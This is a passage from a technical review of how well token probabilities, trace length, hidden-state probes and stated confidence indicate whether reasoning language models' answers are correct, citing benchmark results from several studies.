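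It isn't clear why the datasets differ. Short traces can't explain it, because the Thinking model's traces were longest on MMMU-Pro-Vision, averaging 1,879 tokens. The single-letter answer format can't explain it either, because the PRR of the sequence probability dropped when Welch and colleagues prompted the Instruct model to reason on the same questions. It fell from 0.450 to 0.123, and from 0.521 to 0.124 for the 32-billion-parameter version.

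They also averaged the answer's log probability over ten runs, each with its own trace. This average can reflect some variation between traces, but it doesn't measure whether the runs agree on an answer. For the Thinking model, averaging raised the result on MMMU-Pro-Vision from 0.447 to 0.556 but lowered it on the pets dataset from 0.645 to −0.057. No token-based score in the study was reliable on all four datasets.

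### The evidence from safety and hallucination detectors

The best evidence in favour of token scores comes from *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study that uses models as detectors. A model labels a text "Safe" or "Unsafe", or labels an answer "PASS" or "FAIL" depending on whether a supplied document supports it. The token score is the probability of "Unsafe" or "FAIL" divided by the total probability of the two labels. To get the score after reasoning, Chegini and colleagues let the model finish its trace, append the start of the label field and read the probabilities for the next token.

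A detector that raises many false alarms is of little use in a product, so the threshold is set to let at most 1% of harmless cases trigger an alarm. Recall is then the share of unsafe texts or unsupported answers that the detector still catches. The table shows how reasoning changed the results for three reasoning models from 2025.

| Model and task | AUROC | Recall at 1% false alarms | Recall at 5% false alarms |
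|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, safety | 0.872 → 0.858 | 31.7% → 8.1% | 59.1% → 40.2% |
| K2-Think, safety | 0.889 → 0.881 | 39.8% → 16.1% | 62.9% → 49.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, safety | 0.894 → 0.880 | 39.9% → 22.3% | 63.4% → 54.9% |
| QwQ-32B, hallucination | 0.889 → 0.921 | 51.8% → 39.2% | 65.6% → 69.1% |
| K2-Think, hallucination | 0.903 → 0.934 | 54.4% → 53.3% | 69.6% → 68.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, hallucination | 0.888 → 0.917 | 51.3% → 35.0% | 65.9% → 66.0% |

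Over the whole range of thresholds, reasoning cost little on safety and helped on hallucinations. The damage was concentrated at the strictest limit.

The comparison with stated confidence covers only QwQ-32B on nine safety sets. There the model wrote its label together with a confidence from 0 to 100. At the 1% limit, the average recall was:

| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
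| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Chegini and colleagues conclude that token scores are substantially better than stated confidence for this kind of work. That is clearly true without reasoning, but with reasoning the lead is 1.3 percentage points, and stated confidence did better on three of the nine sets, including OpenAI's moderation set, where it led by 29.0% to 6.7%. The token score is also very sensitive to the prompt. QwQ-32B's recall after reasoning was 8.1% with the prompt that asks only for a label, as in the larger table, and 16.8% with the prompt that also asks for a confidence. That 8.7-point difference is several times the 1.3-point gap between token scores and stated confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found similarly close results on question answering, with stated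 confidence ahead in four of seven comparisons for reasoning models.

Even so, the token score detects 17% of unsafe texts at such a strict limit, or 53% of hallucinations for K2-Think. This is far better than the near-random rankings that Welch and colleagues found on MathVista. Several features of the detection task might explain the difference.

**The score includes the verdict.** The AUROC of a detector measures how well it separates unsafe texts from safe ones. In question answering, it measures how well confidence separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. A detector can do well on its own task with a confidence that contains no information at all. Suppose it only ever outputs 0 or 1. Its AUROC is then

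$$\frac{\text{recall} + (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}{2}$$

On the safety sets, QwQ-32B had a recall of 79.2% and a false-alarm rate of 17.3% at its default threshold after reasoning. Its verdicts alone, without their probabilities, would therefore give an AUROC of 0.81, while the full token score reached 0.858. On hallucinations, the verdicts alone would give 0.86, and the token score reached 0.921. The probabilities add something, but most of the AUROC comes from the model choosing the right label, which would not count on a test of whether confidence tracks correctness.

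A two-way label may also produce a better token probability, but this isn't guaranteed. The yes/no check is a partial test of this, because it asks about correctness directly and still reads the answer from a single token. In Welch and colleagues' comparison of the Instruct and Thinking models, the PRR of this check fell on all four datasets. It ended well above the sequence probability on the pets (0.538 against 0.120) and MathVista (0.291 against 0.011), but below it on MMMU-Pro-Vision (0.112 against 0.357). *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested a true/false version on GPT-4.1 mini and found only weak rank correlations with correctness, 0.19 on the science questions of GPQA and 0.12 on the mathematics competition AIME, with 50 questions from each.

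**Strict limits need a fine-grained score.** Given 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe texts, a detector with QwQ-32B's average figures would flag 173 safe texts and 792 unsafe ones at the default threshold. To meet the 1% limit, it would have to drop 163 of the 173 false alarms, which it can do only by raising the threshold within the group it has already flagged. This part of the task does test whether confidence tracks correctness. At a recall of 8.1%, only 81 of the 792 correct alarms remain. Dropping alarms at random until ten false ones were left would keep about 46 correct ones, so the token score was only somewhat better than chance at telling correct alarms from false ones.

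Stated confidence has an extra limitation here, because the model can only write whole numbers and tends to reuse a few of them. If 30 of the 1,000 safe texts get "Unsafe" with a confidence of 100, the highest possible score, no threshold can catch any unsafe texts while keeping the false-alarm rate below 3%. Chegini and colleagues suggest this explanation, and their results fit it. With reasoning, stated confidence caught 0% of unsafe texts on four of the nine sets and more than 28% on four others. They also report a rank correlation of 0.81 between the two scores after reasoning, but scores that agree about which texts are unsafe will correlate strongly even if they disagree about which verdicts are doubtful.

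This advantage of token scores matters much less to someone who wants to send the least certain fifth of a model's answers to a human expert. A confidence score with only a few distinct values may be enough for that.

**Reasoning can improve results by making the verdicts more accurate, even if the confidence scores attached to them are no better.** On CovidQA, one of the hallucination sets, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-alarm limit from 26.6% to 70.6%. But with reasoning, its false-alarm rate was only 2.4% at the default threshold, so there were few false alarms left to filter out using the confidence score.

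The study's main finding agrees with the results on question answering. QwQ-32B's token score lost almost half its recall at the 1% limit with one prompt and about three quarters with the other. Chegini and colleagues also tracked the token score during reasoning on harmless texts that Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged. In one example, the probability of "Unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%.

### What rescaling can and cannot repair

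A common remedy for overconfident probabilities is temperature scaling. It takes a set of questions with known answers and fits a single number $T$ that makes the probabilities match the success rate as closely as possible. With two options, the rescaled probability is

$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 moves probabilities away from 0 and 1. With $T = 3$, 0.94 becomes 0.71, 0.99 becomes 0.82 and 0.999 becomes 0.91. This makes small differences near 1 easy to see, provided the program kept enough decimal places. If it had rounded both 0.999 and 0.9999 to 1.00, no formula could distinguish them.

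Rescaling answer-token probabilities calibrates them well. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), temperature-scaled probabilities had an expected calibration error of 0.03 to 0.11 across four models, compared with 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was not rescaled, so the gap reflects the rescaling at least as much as the choice between token probabilities and stated confidence.

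The order of the answers is another matter, because a function that always increases leaves every wrongly ordered pair in the wrong order. (Temperature scaling with more than two options can swap a few answers, because the result also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other options. It isn't designed to improve the ranking.)

An ideal correction would replace each score $s$ with the actual success rate among answers that have that score, $P(\text{correct} \mid s)$. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on MathVista, where the ranking is close to random, that rate is about the same at every score, so the correction would turn nearly every probability into 0.80, the model's overall accuracy. ECE would drop from 0.189 to almost zero, but a user still couldn't tell which fifth of the answers was wrong. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, higher scores do go with more right answers, so the corrected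 probabilities would still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

A correction of this kind also depends heavily on the questions used to fit it. When every score is close to 1, the corrected value is roughly the model's accuracy on those questions. A correction fitted on MathVista and applied to MMMU-Pro-Vision would give a confidence of about 0.80, but the model is right only 57% of the time on the second benchmark.

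When a score no longer ranks correct answers above wrong ones, improving the ranking takes information from outside the score. One source is the question's subject. If a model is usually right about biology and often wrong about moral disputes, a separate correction for each subject will put the biology answers first, though it won't help rank the answers within biology. Another source is the probability the model gives when it doesn't reason. Chegini and colleagues averaged QwQ-32B's token scores with and without reasoning, and recall on CovidQA at the 1% limit rose to 79.2%, compared with 70.6% and 26.6% for the separate scores. But for Qwen2.5-32B, a chat model, the average caught 33.0% of unsafe texts across the safety sets, while the score without reasoning caught 36.1%.

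## Do token probabilities inside the trace, or its length, say more?

Most of a reasoning model's uncertainty is gone by the time it writes its answer, because it has already committed to one trace. But the model chose that trace token by token, and a program can record the probabilities at every step. If the model nearly wrote "Saturn" halfway through, the token it wrote instead has a relatively low probability, even if the "Jupiter" at the end has a probability of 0.99. Researchers have tried to recover the lost uncertainty from these probabilities, the model's internal states, and the trace's length.

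### Token confidence in DeepConf

DeepConf, which Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Deep Think with Confidence*, starts with a score for every token. At position $t$ it takes the $k$ most likely candidates and averages their log probabilities with the sign reversed:

$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_t^{(j)}$$

The score is high when the model is sure. If one candidate has nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities, whose logarithms are large negative numbers. The score averages the logarithms and flips the sign, so it comes out high. With three candidates at 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the score is 3.08. It falls to 1.61 for 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and to 1.11 for 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30.

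DeepConf then averages the scores over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and uses the lowest average as the confidence of the whole trace. Here is the same calculation on an invented trace of eight tokens, with a window of three:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 3.08 | 3.08 | 1.61 | 1.11 | 1.61 | 3.08 | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| Mean of last three | – | – | 2.59 | 1.93 | 1.44 | 1.93 | 2.59 | 3.08 |

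The trace scores 1.44. Its overall mean is about 2.5, so averaging the whole trace would have hidden most of the dip, and the last token alone doesn't show it. The score can rank traces, but it isn't a probability and has no upper limit, so its calibration can't be measured until someone rescales it.

Fu, Wang and colleagues drew 512 traces for each question, used the score to keep the 10% with the highest confidence, and took a vote among the answers from those traces. For DeepSeek-8B (a Qwen3 model trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1), this beat the best result of plain majority voting by an average of 5.3 percentage points across four mathematics contests, with gains ranging from 0.3 to 9.4 points. One of the contests, HMMT25, has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

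They also stopped traces early. They used 16 complete traces to set a threshold, then cut off any new trace whose window average fell below it. With GPT-OSS-120B on the AIME 2025 contest, this used 84.7% fewer tokens than the full vote, and accuracy was 97.9% compared with 97.1%.

The benefit comes from discarding less confident traces. When Fu, Wang and colleagues kept all 512 traces and only weighted their votes by mean confidence, accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points in any of 14 comparisons. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and dataset, and none significantly beat an unweighted vote. But discarding traces can also lower accuracy. When GPT-OSS-120B voted with only the 10% of traces that were most confident over their last 2,048 tokens, its accuracy on HMMT25 fell from 92.9% to 88.9%.

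### An audit of DeepConf against trace length

Low confidence in the worst window might mark the place where the reasoning broke down, or it might just mean that the trace was long and had more windows. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model from 2025. The model wrote 16 traces for each of 500 problems, 200 from MATH500 (competition mathematics) and 300 from GSM8K (grade-school word problems). The AUROC compares right and wrong traces for the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems can't affect it.

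| Ranking of traces | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's lowest window, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

For the last row, Mallappa fitted a line that predicts the score from the logarithm of the trace's length, then ranked the traces by the part of the score that the line didn't explain. This ranking was no better than chance.

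The cause is largely statistical. A longer series has more values, so its lowest value tends to be lower. Averaging over a window of 2,048 tokens doesn't cancel this effect, because token confidence drifts slowly over stretches longer than the window, and averaging leaves those drifts in place. If each token's confidence were independent of its neighbours', averaging would shrink the random variation by a factor of about 45 and nearly cancel the effect.

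In single MATH500 traces of at least 6,144 tokens, Mallappa found that the lowest window average fell by 0.74 as the portion read grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. Shuffling the tokens, which destroys the drift, reduced the fall to 0.15. In an artificial signal with the same drift but randomly placed dips, the lowest window average fell by 1.10. A trace can therefore get a low score even if its reasoning didn't fail at any particular point.

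On GSM8K, this explanation applies to only a minority of traces, because 75% of the traces that reached an answer were shorter than one window. The score for these short traces is their mean confidence, which was also lower in longer traces.

Mallappa also found that filtering traces didn't reliably improve the vote, but MATH500 left little room for improvement. The full vote was right on 92.0% of problems, and only 92.5% had at least one right trace among the 16. GSM8K left more room (91.0% and 98.0%), and there the best filter reached 93.3%, though no score helped consistently. The model was also much smaller than GPT-OSS-120B, and only 31 MATH500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. If doubt makes a trace both longer and less confident, adjusting for length also removes some of the signal of doubt. The audit is good evidence that DeepConf's score added nothing beyond length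 for this model. It doesn't show whether that holds for the large models and hard contests where DeepConf did best, but ranking those traces by length would be an easy way to test it.

### Trace length as a confidence score

Trace length is easier to obtain than token confidence because it requires no access to probabilities. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, tested it on ten question sets with four reasoning models of 32 billion parameters and two of 7 billion, all derived from Qwen2.5. They treated a shorter trace as a sign of higher confidence. Averaged over datasets and prompts, the AUROC of trace length was within 0.02 to 0.03 of that of stated confidence for every model.

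For OpenThinker2-32B, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.616 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, to 0.810 on TriviaQA, and averaged 0.728. Length and stated confidence carry partly different information. When Devic and colleagues put both on the same scale and added them, the sum was the best score in 110 of 120 cases for the 32-billion-parameter models.

Trace length signals correctness partly because harder questions take longer to work through and produce more errors, but difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Devic and colleagues grouped 10,000 mathematics questions by GPT-4o's difficulty ratings, and within each level, length still distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than chance. Mallappa's comparison controls for difficulty better because it compares traces for the same question, and shorter traces were still more often right.

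Another possible cause is the training algorithm GRPO, which divides each response's reward signal by its length. A wrong response of 2,000 tokens gets half the penalty per token of a wrong response of 1,000 tokens, so training may teach a model to write longer responses when it is wrong. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and with a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with Dr. GRPO, so the increase doesn't require the division. Both results were well below the 0.728 of OpenThinker2-32B, a larger model trained to imitate another reasoning model's traces.

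Devic and colleagues' preferred explanation is forking tokens, words such as "maybe" and "wait" at which the model's next-token probabilities are widely spread. They counted how often the 50 most uncertain tokens appeared in each trace, and the rank correlation between this count and trace length was typically well over 0.8. For OpenThinker2-32B on TriviaQA, counting "maybe" alone gave an AUROC of 0.814, slightly higher than using length.

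Althoubi interprets the same correlation the other way, arguing that hedging words predict errors because long traces contain more of them. For Qwen3-8B on MATH500, the count of hedging expressions had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after adjusting for length. Their frequency per token still had an AUROC of about 0.61. In Mallappa's data, wrong MATH500 traces also had slightly more reflection words per thousand tokens than right ones (6.7 versus 5.8). Most of the signal is therefore shared with length, but we can't tell from the correlations which causes the other. A "wait" often begins another round of checking, so hedging may itself make the trace longer.

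Trace length should fail as a confidence score when it varies little, or when it varies for reasons unrelated to errors. Althoubi tested eight open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Gemma 3 families. The AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. A fixed thinking budget would also make length less informative by pushing traces towards one length. Devic and colleagues found that length also worked less well on the hardest questions, where the models were mostly wrong.

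A cut-off in tokens doesn't carry over well between settings. Two thousand tokens may be long for a trivia question but very short for a contest problem, and some models usually write more than others. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks, but the groups overlapped heavily. On TriviaQA, part of the spread came from differences between the three models' usual trace lengths.

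Whether reasoning training makes length a useful confidence signal depends on the task. Devic and colleagues found that length was nearly useless in their models before reasoning training. Althoubi found almost no difference on MATH500, where length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. Gemma-3-27B, which has no reasoning training, had the highest value. Althoubi attributes the disagreement to answer format, since most of Devic and colleagues' questions were multiple-choice. Format can't fully explain it, because TriviaQA asks for free answers, and the AUROC of length for Qwen2.5-7B on that dataset still rose from 0.538 to between 0.64 and 0.68 after reinforcement learning. A better explanation is that an ordinary chat model already writes more steps for a harder mathematics problem, but needs reasoning training before it writes more for a harder factual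 question.

### Which part of the response to read

Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), in *TERMINATOR*, used DeepConf's token score to study when a reasoning model arrives at its answer. They took 3,200 traces on mathematics, science and coding, used a language model to find where each trace first reached its final answer, and aligned the traces at that point. Token confidence averaged across the traces spiked sharply there, but ordinary fluctuations hid the spike in any single trace.

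The spike appears when the model reaches its final answer, whether or not that answer is correct, so it is much more useful for saving tokens than for judging whether to trust the answer. Nagle and colleagues trained a classifier to detect when the answer had appeared and end the trace there, which shortened traces by 14% to 55% on average across four benchmarks.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that low entropy in the final-answer tokens correlated only weakly with accuracy. The correlation was much higher for the last part of the response than for the first. The paper's method trains a model without correct answers by rewarding low entropy in its token probabilities, and these correlations were measured to decide which tokens to reward. (According to the paper's introduction, the final-answer tokens had the strongest correlation,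 which contradicts the section that reports the measurements.) The models were Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral chat models with responses of at most 3,072 tokens, so the result may not hold for long traces.

How uncertainty changes over a trace may also help. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes each trace by features such as how steeply and how steadily its uncertainty falls. Across five models on GSM8K and ProntoQA logic puzzles, these features predicted whether answers were right with an AUROC of up to 0.807.

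### The attention-chain method

All these scores describe the one trace the model wrote. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, instead try to estimate the probability of the answer summed over all possible traces. That sum has far too many terms to compute, so they keep only the tokens that seem to matter most.

Their method works backwards from the answer. It first finds up to three tokens that most influenced the answer, using the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. It then finds the tokens that most influenced those, and continues until it reaches the question. It keeps at most ten tokens from this chain, those whose internal representations are most similar to the answer's. Finally, it swaps one token at a time for any alternative with a probability above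 0.01 and adds up the probabilities of the resulting versions. On average there are about seven versions, including the original.

Li and colleagues tested nine models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, eight of them chat models from 2024. These are averages over all nine:

| Score | GSM8K, AUROC | GSM8K, ECE | MATH, AUROC | MATH, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 0.607 | 0.484 | 0.739 | 0.437 |
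| Attention chain | 0.613 | 0.336 | 0.695 | 0.258 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.790 | 0.500 |
| Five sampled runs | 0.664 | 0.289 | 0.795 | 0.158 |

The attention chain improved calibration but not ranking, which got worse on MATH. The calibration gain is also less impressive than it looks, because Li and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half the answers were wrong. Under that condition, any method that lowers probabilities from near 1 towards 0.5 reduces ECE, even if it lowers them all by the same amount.

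The probability of the whole response ranks answers well because longer responses are less probable, and wrong responses tended to be longer. Li and colleagues report that this advantage diminished on GSM8K, where right and wrong responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B were similar in length.

The attention chain adds little computing time because the program can evaluate all the versions in parallel. For Llama-3.1-8B with responses of about 500 tokens, it took only slightly longer than generating the answer once. Asking for a stated confidence took longer, and sampling five runs took far longer. The method requires access to the model's attention weights, so it can't be used on models available only through an API.

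The attention-chain method saves computation by leaving the rest of the trace unchanged, which is probably its main weakness. Suppose a trace about the British head of state assumed the year was 2021. If that token were changed to 2024 and the model generated the rest again, it could reach King Charles. The attention-chain method keeps the later sentences, which would still support Queen Elizabeth, so the model could still easily copy that answer from them. The method has also had little testing on long reasoning. The only reasoning model tested, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, was limited to 1,536 tokens on the mathematics sets.

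### Hidden states

A model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally at each token, may contain information that its output probabilities lack. Researchers read them with a probe, a small classifier trained on traces marked as right or wrong. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that probes could tell whether an answer reached during the trace was correct. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.95, and 0.79 after only the first reasoning step, while the models' stated confidence hardly differed between wrong traces (4.55 out of 5) and right ones (4.87). The main finding held across nine models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.157 for a probe on Qwen3-1.7B and 0.121 on Qwen3-14B. But a probe that predicts errors after one step may mostly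 be detecting that the question is hard. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this against a baseline that used length, token confidence and question difficulty. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to the baseline when comparing answers across questions, though they still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question. A probe also needs open weights and a supply of marked answers, so it can't replace the confidence signals that users of closed models have lost.

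## Is stated confidence better calibrated after long reasoning than without it?

Users can ask a model how confident it is even without access to its hidden states or token probabilities. The long traces that reasoning models produce usually make this stated confidence better calibrated, but how much depends on the questions and on the form in which the model has to give its confidence. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that a chain-of-thought prompt did not improve the calibration of chat models' stated confidence.

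### Reasoning models and their chat counterparts

Yoon and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They paired six open reasoning models from 2025, each with about 32 billion parameters, with chat models built on the same base models. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain factual questions, and the other four sets are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two difficult multiple-choice exams. Every model got the same instructions to solve the question step by step, assess its confidence step by step, and then choose one of ten confidence bins.

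Three of the reasoning models (R1-Distill-Qwen, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1) rarely carried out the second step. Yoon and colleagues therefore let each model finish reasoning, added a sentence beginning "Okay, now let's assess my overall thinking process", and had it continue. A user who only asks these models for a confidence number will usually get a trace without that assessment.

These are the results on the factual questions for three of the pairs, with the chat model first:

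| Pair and dataset | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen, TriviaQA | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1, TriviaQA | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep, TriviaQA | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen, NonambigQA | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
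| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1, NonambigQA | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep, NonambigQA | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

Four of the six reasoning results are less accurate than the chat results, so higher accuracy can't explain the lower ECE here. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was seven percentage points less accurate than GLM-4 but still better calibrated. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, their mean confidence would equal their accuracy plus their ECE, or about 0.89 for GLM-4 and 0.78 for GLM-Z1. GLM-Z1's confidence would then be about 11 points lower than GLM-4's, which is more than the seven-point gap in accuracy.

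Qwen2.5-Instruct's stated confidence fell in the top two bins for more than 80% of the TriviaQA questions. R1-Distill-Qwen used more of the scale, and above 60% its confidence closely matched its accuracy. But its confidence rarely fell below 55%. This hurts calibration only a little on TriviaQA, where its accuracy is 73%, but much more on NonambigQA, where its accuracy is 49%.

Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model did strictly better on all the calibration metrics in 33 of 36 settings. However, their main tables give identical figures for QwQ and for Qwen3 in thinking mode on all six datasets, so at least one set must be a mistake. They also missed a fourth exception, the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, where R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly higher ECE than Qwen2.5-Instruct (0.105 against 0.094). If we leave out QwQ and Qwen3, the reasoning model still did better on every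 metric in 20 of 24 settings.

In the three exceptions that Yoon and colleagues do discuss, the chat model had a higher AUROC than the reasoning model. GLM-4 ranked its answers better than GLM-Z1 on both sets of mathematics questions (0.681 against 0.633, and 0.794 against 0.783), and EXAONE-3.5 did better than EXAONE-Deep on the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA (0.567 against 0.542). Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format. They say a chat model tends to state 95% confidence when it finds its answer among the options, and to pick the closest option and state 85% when it doesn't. They call the resulting advantage unearned. That seems too harsh, since failing to find an answer among the options is evidence of a mistake, and a user could act on it. But this evidence isn't available on questions without options.

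### The form of the question matters

The ten bins turn out to be important. Yoon and colleagues repeated the factual tests with a prompt that asked for a probability directly, such as 0.95. Calibration generally got worse for both types of model, and on NonambigQA most of the reasoning models lost their advantage in ECE:

| Pair, on NonambigQA | ECE, bins | ECE, direct number | AUROC, bins | AUROC, direct number |
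|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.720 → 0.749 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.217 → 0.306 | 0.643 → 0.721 | 0.702 → 0.784 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.357 → 0.330 | 0.721 → 0.743 | 0.647 → 0.796 |

The reasoning models' advantage in ranking, by contrast, was larger with direct numbers in all three pairs. On TriviaQA they still did better on both measures. So a long trace seems to give a model better information about which answers are doubtful, but the confidence it states can still be too high or too low overall, which rescaling can correct.

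The decoding method also affects the comparison. The main results use greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most likely token, although developers usually recommend random sampling for reasoning models. With sampling, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.070, still well below Qwen2.5-Instruct's 0.129. Its AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.769 for Qwen2.5-Instruct, so it no longer had a small lead in ranking. That lead was already uncertain, because AUROC varied with a standard deviation of about 0.02 when Yoon and colleagues drew new sets of 1,000 TriviaQA questions.

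The cleanest comparison is between Qwen3 with thinking on and off. Its main results are among the duplicated figures, but Yoon and colleagues also tested it using only verbal labels for confidence, such as "Almost certain", and those results are not duplicated. Thinking lowered ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA. AUROC rose from 0.673 to 0.778 on TriviaQA and from 0.600 to 0.710 on NonambigQA. Accuracy rose by at most 2.5 percentage points, far too little to explain these improvements.

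Better prompts can narrow the gap for chat models. Yoon and colleagues asked for either four candidate answers with a confidence for each, or a confidence after each of four reasoning steps. Most reasoning models still did better, but EXAONE-3.5 had a lower ECE than EXAONE-Deep on NonambigQA with the four-step prompt (0.269 against 0.288), and a slightly higher AUROC on TriviaQA with the four-candidate prompt.

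### What in the trace changes the number

In one example, Yoon and colleagues asked R1-Distill-Qwen which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. They cut off its reasoning trace at every token and prompted it for an answer and a confidence. The answer was always Cleisthenes, which is correct. The confidence rose when the trace reached his creation of the council, fell when Pericles came up, and rose again when the trace ruled Pericles out.

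To test whether such changes in confidence improve calibration, Yoon and colleagues cut the reasoning traces on the factual questions at every tenth of their length, had the model answer at each cut, and measured its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence stated before thinking, which concerns whether the model can solve the question, from confidence stated afterwards, which concerns a particular answer. Because the model answered at every cut, all of Yoon and colleagues' measurements concern a particular answer.

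The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily along their traces, and the trends were statistically significant on every metric except ECE for Qwen3 in thinking mode. For R1-Distill-Qwen on TriviaQA, AUROC rose by about 0.008 per tenth of the trace. Chat models mostly showed no significant trend, and when they did, their calibration usually got worse. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

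Yoon and colleagues chose factual questions for this test because accuracy stays fairly stable, though not constant, when a trace ends early. With each additional tenth of the trace, GLM-Z1's accuracy on TriviaQA rose by about 0.009, or nine percentage points over the whole trace, while its ECE fell by about 0.016. If its confidence had stayed the same, the higher accuracy alone could have produced more than half of that fall. The rise in AUROC is harder to explain by higher accuracy.

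They then edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning traces in three ways and had the model answer again from the edited text. The first version left out the added confidence assessment. For the second, GPT-4.1 removed hedging phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". For the third, GPT-4.1 removed everything that didn't directly support the final answer, including alternatives and backtracking.

| Version of the trace | TriviaQA, ECE | TriviaQA, AUROC | NonambigQA, ECE | NonambigQA, AUROC |
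|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No confidence assessment | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original in all three edited versions. Leaving out the confidence assessment did little harm to calibration, which eases concern about having forced the model to include one. Removing the alternatives and backtracking did the most harm. With only the remaining argument for one answer, the model was about as badly calibrated as with no trace, though it still ranked its answers better.

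This is good evidence that stated confidence depends on what the trace contains. It is weaker evidence that exploring alternatives makes a model a better judge of its answers, because the editing left only evidence in favour of the answer, and a careful human reader would also be too confident after reading that. The edits also overlap. In the original trace of an example about the Order of the Elephant, a Danish decoration, the model considers Sweden and Norway and says it is "not 100% certain". The version without alternatives also lacks the hedges, so some of its effect may come from their absence.

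Without the hedging phrases, the model was more overconfident, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on both datasets. On TriviaQA it almost always stated either 95% or 65% confidence, and its answers were generally right at 95% and wrong at 65%. Hedges therefore seem to lower confidence on right and wrong answers alike, which brings average confidence closer to actual accuracy but makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports a consistent result for reasoning models. Among answers to the same question, admitting uncertainty in the trace was almost unrelated to being right (+0.01), while self-correction was positively associated with it (+0.27).

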